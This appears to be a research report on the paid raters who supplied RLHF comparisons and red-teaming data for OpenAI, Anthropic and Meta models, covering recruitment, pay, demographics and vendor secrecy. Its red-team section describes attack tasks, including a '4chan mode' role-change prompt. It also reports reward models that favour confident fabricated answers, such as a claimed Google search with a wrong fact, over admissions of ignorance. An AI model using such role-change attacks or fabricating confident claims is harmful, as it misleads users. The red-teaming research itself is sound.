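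The rankings were a much larger job. The raters ranked answers to 33,207 prompts for training and another 17,887 for checking the reward model. An even split among 40 people would be nearly 1,300 prompts each, but OpenAI didn't publish how it divided the work. The training rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before subtracting ties, which OpenAI dropped.

Early in the project, raters marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped the question because raters had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. OpenAI replaced it with more concrete questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

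Ouyang and colleagues also explain why raters put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness only in the final evaluations. Training for harmlessness would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Which requests it should refuse depends on where a customer uses it, and the researchers left that problem for later. As a result, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic, though it wrote less when asked to be respectful.

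Even the evaluation instructions left room for judgement. Raters could favour a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This applies the standards of polite commercial service to questions that have little to do with it.

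Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey like the one in 2020.

| | Summarization raters, 2020 (21 people) | InstructGPT raters (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | none | 22% |
| White | 43% | 32% |
| Southeast Asian | 24% | 53% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| University degree | 86% | 89% |

Ouyang and colleagues write that their raters came mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Their survey figures don't fit this well, because Americans and Filipinos together made up only 39% of respondents, and the Bangladeshi respondents were from South Asia. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian". About three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and none were 65 or older.

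In a second survey, 17 of the 19 agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly, and all were glad to have done the work. But raters who had a good experience may have been more likely to answer a survey from a current or former client. Answers from the roughly 20 raters who didn't respond could also change the demographic results considerably.

### Whom the model was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT to a specific group of people doing a paid job under instructions. They do not claim to have aligned it with "human values", that is, trained it to act as people in general would want. They say the researchers who wrote the instructions also shaped the result, as did the customers whose prompts OpenAI used and, through those customers, some of the people who used their products.

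These groups affected different parts of the training. Raters wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration data. Customers wrote 80% of the prompts for the rankings and all of those used in reinforcement learning, so they largely determined the tasks used in those stages. Customers had no direct say in how the answers were ranked. Raters did the ranking, after the researchers had screened and instructed them. The researchers probably had the most influence on the general standards for a good answer, even though they made few of the choices themselves. Raters had more freedom in cases the instructions didn't cover.

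Customers' interests could also differ from those of their users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. Raters saw only the prompt and the answers, so they couldn't tell what product the text was for or who would read it.

OpenAI used its separate group of unscreened raters, who had produced none of the training data, to test whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. This is good evidence that the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, and that the screening test hadn't selected people whose preferences between the two models were unusual.

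The held-out raters' preferences are much weaker evidence about people unlike them. They too found work through Upwork or Scale AI, and if they followed the same guidelines as the other raters, part of the agreement between the groups came from OpenAI's instructions. The comparison was also easy, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, for example by answering a question about a piece of code with a list of multiple-choice options. People with very different politics or religions could all prefer a model that does what they ask.

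An overall preference rate can also hide disagreement about values, because few prompts raised such questions. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, with a margin of error of three points. Only 0.8% of test prompts asked for a moral judgement. Suppose a new group of raters chose InstructGPT on just 15% of those prompts and otherwise matched the first group. The overall rate would fall by

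$$0.008 \times (85 - 15) \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

which is far too little to notice. Requests for opinionated content were more common, at 11.2% of test prompts. Even there, the new group's preference for InstructGPT could drop from 85% to 60% and lower the overall rate by only 2.8 points, still within the margin.

In a second experiment, OpenAI divided its training raters into five groups, trained the reward model on the choices of four groups and used it to predict those of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices had been in the training data. Since two raters agreed only 72.6% of the time, there wasn't much room to do better. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

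A more informative test would have left out everyone from one country or age group and checked whether the predictions got worse. OpenAI's team was too small for that. Splitting 40 people into five groups puts about eight in each, and seven of the ten nationalities in the survey had only one respondent each.

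## Anthropic's raters on MTurk and Upwork, 2021 to 2022

Anthropic recruited its raters through MTurk and Upwork, according to its papers. It opened its task to a large pool of MTurk workers, saw who did the most work, and then decided whom to keep, whereas OpenAI tested its InstructGPT contractors before hiring them.

Anthropic's standard for its models came from an earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They explained each term in some detail. For example, an honest model should be right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. They also wrote that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys a model has to take responsibility for the definition. The paper included an early version of the chat window with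 two replies.

Askell and colleagues also developed the kind of model that the workers first talked to. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a good assistant. A plain language model given these conversations before a user's message behaved like an assistant, and Anthropic then trained it to behave that way without them. Both replies that a worker chose between were therefore already influenced by two researchers' idea of a good assistant.

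### From an open task to a select group

Bai and colleagues invited US-based MTurk workers with Amazon's Masters qualification. They had also tried workers without the qualification and workers in other countries, but spot checks suggested that these groups produced considerably worse data. The researchers didn't study the difference systematically.

Anthropic assessed only the roughly 20 most active workers, who together had supplied about 80% of the data so far, judging them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's replies, and writing was much easier to check than choices between replies. Anthropic put the workers it liked on a "select" list and banned a few whose data was very poor. A careful worker who did only a handful of tasks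 had little chance of getting on the list, because the researchers looked at volume first.

Anthropic also hired people on Upwork after similarly light vetting. The select group eventually had about 30 members, roughly half from each platform, and regularly received high-priority tasks. Other Masters workers on MTurk worked less regularly, mainly on red-teaming.

### How pay weighted the choices

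Anthropic paid its Upwork workers by the hour and its MTurk workers by the task. The select group had about as many MTurk workers as Upwork workers, but the MTurk workers usually produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. The average MTurk worker therefore made four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker.

Bai and colleagues say this happened because MTurk workers chose to take on more work and because payment by the task encouraged them to get through conversations faster. The researchers found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork. But Anthropic gave every comparison equal weight in training, so MTurk workers had far more influence on the reward model.

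When Anthropic introduced a slower model, workers pointed out that each task now took longer, and the company raised the piece rate. It often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems. Anthropic says it tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

The workers produced three batches of comparisons.

| Batch | Models the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
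|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The model trained on the example conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model choosing which replies to show | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models tuned with RLHF and updated about weekly | 22,000 | None |

In rejection sampling, the language model usually generated 16 replies, and a reward model trained on the base batch picked the best ones for the worker to compare. During the online stage, Upwork workers could also rewrite one of the replies, and Anthropic recorded the rewrite as better than the original. This feature produced 2,200 comparisons, fewer than 10% of the online total.

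The batches total 162,000 comparisons, close to the roughly 160,000 that Chalkidis counts in Anthropic's public release. Workers also wrote the prompts for these comparisons, whereas OpenAI's raters mostly ranked answers to prompts from customers. A small group of people therefore determined both the prompts used to train the model and which replies were preferred.

Before training its reward models on workers' choices, Anthropic trained them on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. These data already contained people's judgments, such as votes for answers and reversals of vandalism. Askell and colleagues had found that this earlier training let large models learn more from a small number of human comparisons.

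### Counting the raters

A head count overstates how many people shaped a dataset if a few of them did most of the work. A common correction is the effective number of raters, meaning the number of equally active people who would give the same concentration. If s_i is the share of the comparisons that person i supplied, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Suppose the 20 most active workers supplied equal parts of their 80%. Each then had a share of 4%, and

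$$N_{\text{eff}} \leq \frac{1}{20 \times 0.04^2} = \frac{1}{0.032} \approx 31$$

This is an upper limit. The calculation leaves out everyone who supplied the other 20%, and including them would lower the result slightly. Differences in how much each of the 20 supplied would lower it further. If five of them had supplied 8% each and the other 15 had split another 40% equally, the effective number would be about 23. The upper limit also means that two comparisons picked at random had at least a 3.2% chance of coming from the same person.

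The limit of 31 applies to the data Anthropic had when it assessed these workers, and not necessarily to the finished dataset. The company then chose whom to keep and hired on Upwork. Bai and colleagues say the mix of workers changed during the project, but they didn't publish each worker's final share.

The select group's weekly figures allow a rough estimate of the effective number of workers in the later period. If 15 MTurk workers equally shared 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons and 15 Upwork workers equally shared the rest, that number was 20 to 22. Including workers outside the group would raise it for the whole dataset, but they mostly did red-teaming. The helpfulness data, nearly three-quarters of the total, may therefore have depended on a few dozen people at most.

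A low effective number means that the size of the dataset is no evidence of how many people's preferences are in it. Another 100,000 comparisons from the same group would measure that group's preferences more precisely without adding anyone else's. A low number doesn't mean that these people had unusual preferences.

### What Anthropic told the workers

Bai and colleagues let the workers largely decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant because they wanted to test a training method, not define these words. They also hoped that varied judgements would make the data more valuable.

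In practice they did this mainly for "harmful". The red-teaming instructions were to get the model to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, but they didn't include a definition of harm.

Anthropic gave much more guidance on "helpful". A pop-up window contained the basic instructions and linked to a page of examples with the researchers' verdicts. The assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, stay polite, avoid pointless chatter and refuse to help with clearly illegal acts. If both replies had serious problems, workers were supposed to choose a button near the middle of the preference scale. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, so workers could use this option to keep a bad pair out of the training data.

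One example was a question about the cost of flying from Dallas to Atlanta. The researchers called a reply with an exact price of $317 "terrible", because the model had no way of knowing it. They praised a reply that admitted this and estimated a few hundred dollars based on a distance of about 2,000 miles. The cities are about 700 miles apart, so the researchers missed a factual error in the reply they praised.

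The same page told workers to check specific claims and to be very suspicious of web links, because the model had no internet access and often made up websites. Workers still often preferred replies with dead links. Piece rates may help explain this, since opening a link took unpaid time and a reply with a link could look well researched at a glance. Comparing MTurk workers with Upwork workers, who were paid for their time, could have tested this explanation.

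The reward models had a similar weakness. Anthropic's researchers tested them on hand-made pairs of answers, and the best reward model chose correctly 86% of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, it preferred an impressive but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, someone asked how US presidential elections work. One answer was that the model didn't know, with a suggestion to use Google. The other included a claim to have searched Google and the wrong number of electors, and the reward model strongly preferred it. The researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, and they think this may partly explain the mistake, because the reward model had learned from workers' choices between model-written replies.

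Midway through the project, the researchers sent the select group a list of more advanced ideas on Slack. They suggested requesting a summary in exactly two bullet points, or asking the model whether it had a family or why it's important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. They also suggested that workers treat confident factual errors as harmful. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with the group on Slack, so its members probably moved closer to Anthropic's standards over time, even without the formal training that OpenAI gave its raters.

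### Why Anthropic couldn't check the choices

Bai and colleagues call the 63% agreement rate between their workers and Anthropic's own researchers poor compared with OpenAI's results. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mistakenly describe this figure as agreement among Anthropic's annotators.

The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is around five points. The sample may also have been unusually hard, because the reward models predicted workers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

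The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though Anthropic had trained it to predict the workers' choices. This is probably because fitting one set of scores to many people's choices cancels out some of their individual mistakes. The result gives some support to the researchers' hope that a large, varied dataset would be as good a use of resources as a smaller, more carefully checked one. But averaging can't correct a mistake that most workers make, such as trusting a dead link.

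Anthropic's researchers asked workers to review one another's conversations instead of using test items like those that Scale AI mixed into its raters' work. Such items are useful only when many people judge the same things, and Anthropic's workers each had their own conversations.

Agreement between the original worker and the reviewer was a poor measure of a conversation's quality. Workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because the better reply was less obvious. Paying for agreement would therefore have encouraged easy questions. Anthropic also kept changing the models, so the choices workers faced in one week weren't comparable with those in another.

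The researchers then considered using people's performance as reviewers to predict how good their own conversations were, but the results didn't match their spot checks. Anthropic had chosen the select group, its most influential raters, on the conjecture that people who write good conversations are also better judges, which it couldn't confirm. The mismatch casts some doubt on that conjecture, but the review scores were too unreliable to disprove it.

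### The red team

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger group that Anthropic paid to attack its models. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 307 people from MTurk and 17 from Upwork, all in the United States, made 38,961 attacks. Anthropic used part of this data to train the reward models that Bai and colleagues describe.

Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. Workers briefly described their plan before starting and rated their success from 0 to 4 at the end. They saw two replies at each turn, which gave them twice as many chances to see the model misbehave.

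MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic found that they could finish at least two sets an hour, for hourly pay of at least $15 to $19. California's minimum wage was $15 an hour in 2022. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Even $15 an hour was several times what the typical worker in the earlier MTurk logs had earned.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The effective number of attackers was therefore at most about 78, more than for the select group but far below the 324 who took part.

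Piece rates encouraged shortcuts here too. Some workers repeatedly asked for "an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues note that MTurk workers had a financial reason to do this.

The group also missed some kinds of attack. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by telling a model to enter "4chan mode", after a website known for offensive posts, but this type of attack didn't appear in the workers' data. When workers asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, the researchers couldn't be sure the workers knew enough to tell which reply was more dangerous.

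Even for ordinary attacks, people disagreed about what counted as success. The researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

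Before starting, Anthropic asked people who had worked on online safety at large technology companies how to protect workers from distressing material. It then warned workers about what they might see, let them choose their topics and encouraged them to take breaks. It had only Upwork workers review other people's attacks. These workers had a Slack channel with the researchers and could preview a conversation and skip it.

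Those experts had also advised Anthropic to pay workers for their time and avoid quotas, because pressure to produce adds to the stress of the material. Anthropic followed this advice for the reviewers but kept paying MTurk attackers by the set.

Ganguli and colleagues report that workers enjoyed the task. Their published detailed survey results come from 15 reviewers, who answered 49 times in total. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. These results are reassuring about the reviewers but provide little evidence about the hundreds of attackers on MTurk, who had less support. Reviewers who found the work upsetting may also have been less likely to keep answering the survey, which the researchers sent over Slack.

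### Who the workers were

Anthropic sent an anonymous survey to the select group and the wider group of MTurk workers. The results for the wider group match those Ganguli and colleagues give for their red team, so the two papers evidently report the same 115 responses.

| | Wider group (115 people) | Select group (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| Under 45 | 59% | 89% |
| 55 or older | 16% | None |
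| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 9% | 4% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

Nearly everyone in the select group answered, compared with just over a third of the red team. The select group's results are also more informative about the helpfulness data, because its members did the high-priority work. But only 28 of them responded, so each person accounts for almost 4% of the results. One respondent was Black and one was Hispanic.

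Both groups were much better educated than Americans in general. Ganguli and colleagues cite census figures showing that about 33% of Americans had a college degree. Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population but were almost absent from both groups. The InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were also highly educated, but most were not American.

These percentages count each worker once, regardless of how many comparisons they made. If the Upwork half of the select group differed from the MTurk half in age or ethnicity, the demographics of the people who made most of the choices would differ from those in the table. Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic couldn't connect anyone's answers to their work. The published results don't cover politics, religion or income, which could affect what someone considers harmful.

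### How much of this applies to Claude

The research models in these papers had up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Anthropic released the first Claude in March 2023, about a year after most of this work. Chalkidis treats the paper by Bai and colleagues as one of the two main sources on how Anthropic trained the first Claude, because the company published no separate documentation for it. The other source describes Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback.

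Anthropic's papers establish only that MTurk and Upwork workers trained its research models. It's reasonable to infer that the first Claude also learned from some of these workers' choices, or at least from data that Anthropic collected in a similar way.

The evidence is weaker still for later versions. Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude 2, also released in 2023, that it had added some human feedback in languages other than English, but didn't say how much. For Claude 3, in 2024, it said that "several data work platforms" hired and managed the people who compared and tested its models, but didn't name the platforms. Chalkidis found a similar statement for Claude 4. Surge AI also worked for Anthropic, so the 30 or so people in the select group can't be treated as representative of the workforce behind the later models.

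## Surge AI, Scale AI and the move to managed workforces, 2022 to 2025

By mid-2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were spending much of their time recruiting and supervising raters. Over the next three years, developers increasingly bought this work from managed vendors, including Surge AI and Scale AI, two of the largest. They also published less and less about the people who rated their models.

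### Why developers turned to vendors

Surge AI explains Anthropic's decision in an undated case study on its website. According to Surge AI, recruiting people with the right skills was laborious, building quality controls was difficult, and making labelling tools took Anthropic's researchers away from their main work. Surge AI also says that Anthropic looked at several other platforms but struggled to get good data from them. Surge AI was selling its services to Anthropic, but its account fits the problems that Bai and colleagues had described.

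Developers also wanted more data than a small group could produce. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports that Meta collected comparisons for its chat model in weekly batches, the last of which contained 249,356. If writing a prompt and comparing two answers takes six minutes, a rater makes 400 comparisons in a 40-hour week, and that batch would have needed more than 600 full-time raters. Anthropic's select group had about 30. Lambert writes that preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that developers either go through "data foundry businesses" or hire a meaningful number of raters themselves.

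Vendors also argued that cheap labels were often wrong. In 2022 Surge rechecked GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion. Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, reports that Surge found 30% of the labels severely wrong. For example, the post "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" was labelled "love". Surge sells labelling services, so the 30% isn't an independent estimate, but the example shows that a rater can know English well and still miss a forum's sarcasm.

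### What a managed vendor does

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after working on content moderation and recommendations at Twitter, Google and Facebook. Surge finds its raters through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, where applicants take tests that resemble the paid work. It offers clients teams with backgrounds in fields such as law, medicine or programming, and monitors raters with hidden quizzes, manual review and performance-tracking software. Scale AI had used similar hidden tests for OpenAI in 2019.

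Clients can use Surge's rating interface or connect their own tools to its workforce. Surge advertises that researchers can start a new job without spending months on long guidelines. Without such guidelines, the vendor and the raters decide more of what counts as a good answer.

Scale AI, founded in 2016, built the worker sites Remotasks, mainly for labelling images, and Outlier, for work on language models. DataAnnotation's site doesn't mention Surge, and Surge signs confidentiality agreements with its customers. A rater may therefore not know which vendor runs the site, let alone which developer will use the answers, so raters' accounts are weak evidence of which models they trained.

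Contrary Research puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and Scale's at $870 million. Surge had about 250 employees, roughly a quarter as many as Scale, and charged from 50% more to ten times more than its competitors. Surge is private and discloses little, so these figures are hard to check.

Surge is also said to have more than a million raters in 50 countries. Dividing its revenue by a million gives $1,200 per rater for the year. DataAnnotation advertised at least $25 an hour in August 2026. At that rate, $1,200 would pay for 48 hours of work, even if Surge had passed all its revenue on to raters. Most raters must therefore have done very little work that year, unless typical pay was far below the advertised rate. As with MTurk, the size of the pool is a poor guide to how many people supplied the judgements.

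### Who supplied whom

The table gives the best evidence for each link between a developer and a vendor. The secondary reports, the weakest grade of evidence, all come from Contrary Research.

| Developer and vendor | Grade of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Scale AI | Developer's papers | Raters for projects published in 2019, 2020 and 2022 |
| OpenAI and Surge AI | Developer's paper | Raters for WebGPT, 2021 |
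| Anthropic and Surge AI | Vendor's case study | Human feedback for RLHF, and red-teaming; no dates or amounts |
| Google and Surge AI | Secondary report | A contract that grew to more than $100 million a year |
| Google and Scale AI | Secondary report | A contract that ended after June 2025 |
| Meta and Surge AI | Secondary report | $150 million of spending in 2024 |
| Meta and Scale AI | Secondary report | Meta as a customer, before it bought 49% of Scale |

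Surge's case study is stronger than an ordinary vendor's claim because it includes an endorsement from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kaplan calls Surge an excellent partner in "supporting our technical AI alignment research" but doesn't mention Claude. Surge, not Kaplan, claims that the partnership helped Anthropic build one of the world's safest and most advanced models.

The case study exists in two versions. In one, Surge AI says that Claude surpasses ChatGPT in many areas, and in the other that Claude 3 surpasses GPT-4. The rest of the account of the partnership is almost the same, so Surge seems to have changed the model's name without adding evidence about what its raters did for Claude 3. Surge also praises the paper by Bai and colleagues, whose raters came from MTurk and Upwork.

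Surge was probably one of the unnamed platforms in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, but its share of the work is unknown. Contrary Research dates Surge's relationship with Anthropic to 2022, which is consistent with when Anthropic stopped working with its own crowd. It dates Surge's relationship with OpenAI to 2021, and the acknowledgements in the WebGPT paper support that date.

OpenAI's links to Scale and Surge are well documented only for its early models. Chalkidis found no information in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 or later models about how it hired raters. Scale and Surge probably kept working for OpenAI, but the early papers can't show what either contributed to GPT-4.

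The evidence shows that Google and Meta paid for this work, but not which models it trained. Meta reportedly paid Surge $150 million in 2024, the year after Llama 2 came out, so the payment doesn't identify Llama 2's raters. Most of Surge's customers also had contracts with its rivals, so even a confirmed supplier may have provided only a small part of a model's data.

### Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons

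The comparison data for Llama 2 is the best-documented large collection from this period. Meta's raters made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, more than eight times as many as Anthropic's workers had made in 2021 and 2022. The first batch had 5,561. Touvron and colleagues say the batches grew because more raters joined and existing ones got faster.

A rater wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and picked one. The rater also marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta told raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones as the model improved. It collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model for each.

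Unlike Anthropic, Meta trained its reward models on the strength of each preference. It subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores before calculating the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{other}} - m)}}$$

In one version, the margin m was 3 for a significantly better answer, 2 for a better one, 1 for a slightly better one and 0 for the rest. If a rater called an answer significantly better and the reward model scored it three points higher than the other answer, the loss was the same as for equal scores without the margin. The reward model therefore had to learn a larger gap to reduce the loss.

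This version raised accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest helpfulness comparisons and from 62.5% to only 62.9% overall. It also made the scores more extreme, which can cause trouble for some reinforcement learning algorithms.

As the model improved, raters increasingly found its two answers almost equally good. The last three batches, collected when choosing was hardest, contain 45% of all the comparisons. The final helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that raters marked as significantly better, but only 54.7% of those marked negligibly better or unsure. A large dataset can therefore include many comparisons that carry little information. Even so, the reward models were still improving as Meta added data.

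Meta also left out every safety comparison in which a rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the remaining data, the chosen answer was safe and the other wasn't in 18% of comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%, according to the raters' own safety labels. Touvron and colleagues explain that they believed people would prefer safer answers. The data can't be used to test that belief, because Meta removed the choices that contradicted it.

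### How Meta chose its raters

Buying data from vendors didn't mean leaving selection to them. Meta gave candidates four tests:

- a timed 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part;
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them, in which candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers;
- 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, in which candidates had to agree with the team on at least 27;
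- a writing test in which candidates answered at least six of 18 prompts and Meta graded the results.

To pass the third test, a candidate had to agree with Meta's team on at least 27 of the 31 questions, or 87%. This was stricter than the 75% agreement OpenAI had aimed for with InstructGPT, although Meta's questions were different and may have been easier. At least some of the people who made comparisons probably took the tests, because Touvron and colleagues say they used them to select people for their "different data collection tasks", and two of the tests included ranking answers. Chalkidis, however, thinks the tests were for people who wrote demonstrations and that it's unclear whether those who made comparisons took them.

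Meta's raters also wrote demonstrations. For prompts that could lead to problematic answers, Meta told them to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. OpenAI had set the opposite priority when it collected InstructGPT's training data. A team of content managers reviewed the annotations and could edit small mistakes or send the work back with feedback.

Meta set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets and got better results from a much smaller set of its own, which eventually reached 27,540 demonstrations. When the researchers examined 180 examples, they found that the model's answers were often as good as the raters'. The researchers stopped collecting demonstrations and put more effort into comparisons.

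Touvron and colleagues also report that data from different vendors led to "markedly different" model performance. They describe the vendors' work in detail but do not name the vendors Meta chose or explain what caused the difference. Chalkidis found no information about how many raters took part or who they were.

Meta's bill isn't public either. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, an article on the model's release, estimates that the preference data cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $17.60 per comparison. In 2022 Anthropic paid its red-team workers on MTurk $1.50 to $1.90 for a whole conversation, which could include several comparisons. The gap doesn't show that Meta's raters earned more, because a vendor's price also includes recruitment, checking and profit, and Llama 2's raters worked with longer answers.

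For Llama 3, raters still compared answers from two different models, but Meta also encouraged them to edit the answer they chose to improve it, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Some comparisons therefore ranked three answers, with the edited one first. Editing gave raters more direct influence over the model's wording than choosing alone did.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, which valued the company at about $29 billion. The shares had no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new Superintelligence Labs.

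The deal was a problem for Scale's other customers, such as OpenAI and Google, because they would have been sending information about their unreleased models to a company half-owned by a competitor. A developer that collects comparisons as Meta did for Llama 2 regularly sends raters unreleased versions of its model, along with instructions describing what it wants the model to do. A vendor that handles this material can learn where the model is weak and what its developer is trying to fix.

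According to Contrary Research, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale, and rivals such as Surge and Mercor gained business. Leaving was easy partly because developers already used several vendors. A security breach in March 2026 briefly drove customers away from Mercor too. Developers switch vendors so quickly that a developer's suppliers in one year are poor evidence of who rated its models in the next.

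### What developers stopped publishing

In 2022 readers could find out who supplied OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters, how the companies selected them and what instructions the raters received. Chalkidis's review found that the documentation for later models omits much of this information.

| Documentation | Supplier | Raters | Selection | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Upwork and Scale AI | About 40, with a survey of their backgrounds | Tests and agreement with researchers | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts |
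| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | MTurk and Upwork | About 30 in the select group, with a survey | Activity and quality of writing | About 160,000 comparisons, published |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Unnamed vendors | Not given | Four tests | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Claude 3, 2024 | Several unnamed platforms | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Unnamed vendors | Not given | Not given | Not given |
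| GPT-5, 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Google never published as much. It said in its documentation for the first Gemini models that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but did not say whether these included preference comparisons.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader measure, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build and release models. The average score also fell, from 58 the year before to about 40. Meta's score dropped by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

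These falls don't measure how much information the companies withdrew, because the researchers changed many of the questions in 2025 and added companies they hadn't scored before. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Wan and colleagues did find some cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had published earlier. Chalkidis's comparison is better evidence about raters, because he asked the same questions about each generation of models.

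The 2025 index has three questions about data made by people, covering its main sources, developers' instructions for producing it, and the workers' pay, location and protections. A company could answer all three without releasing any comparisons.

### Reasons for secrecy

Chalkidis considers several explanations for the decline, including trade secrecy. Developers have a reason to keep their instructions and data private, since a competitor could copy them, but the names of their vendors are much less sensitive. Surge has worked for many of the leading developers, and its website advertises Anthropic as a customer. Publishing the number of raters or the countries they live in would give competitors little they could use.

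Surge has given different reasons for its secrecy. In 2023 it said its clients demanded confidentiality, and in 2025 Chen said the company had been too busy to discuss its work. The confidentiality explanation is plausible for some contracts, but the Anthropic case study shows that customers sometimes agree to publicity.

Developers may also have had nothing new to report because they kept using the same methods. That might justify not explaining again how reward models work, but it doesn't justify leaving out who the raters were or what instructions they followed, since these can change with every model. These details would fit in a few paragraphs, and some of the documents Chalkidis examined run to about 100 pages.

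Chalkidis also points to the growing use of AI feedback and other model-generated data. Meta said that models generated most of the data it used to tune Llama 3. But Anthropic still used human comparisons for Claude 3, and Meta reportedly spent $150 million with Surge in the year it released Llama 3. Some of that money may have paid for evaluations or specialist work instead of comparisons. Even so, developers were spending heavily on human work while publishing almost nothing about the people who did it.

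IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, so a company can disclose far more and still sell its models. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for such details before they buy. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta want to avoid very low scores but gain little from high ones.

Secrecy can also protect developers from questions about how vendors treat their workers. Chalkidis notes that journalists have reported since 2023 on the outsourcing of this work, mainly to poorer countries, but developers don't acknowledge it in their documentation. He calls this "labor obfuscation". It isn't clear from the documentation whether developers intended this, but omitting vendors' names makes it harder to connect a complaint about pay or conditions with the company whose model the work improved.

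## Pay, control and legal status of raters, 2021 to 2026

Developers rarely say who labels their data, but reporters have sometimes traced a complaint about pay to a particular model. In the best-known case, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi, Kenya, had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had worked on a detector for toxic content that it later built into ChatGPT, which makes the link stronger than in most press reports about suppliers.

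### Labelling text for a safety filter

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text. About three dozen workers read and labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier that could recognize similar text, block it before it reached a ChatGPT user, and help remove it from the training data of later models.

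These labels weren't preference comparisons. They helped decide what ChatGPT wouldn't show people, not how it should answer.

The work still required judgement. In March 2022 a labeller read a story in which a character is raped but later seems to take part willingly, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

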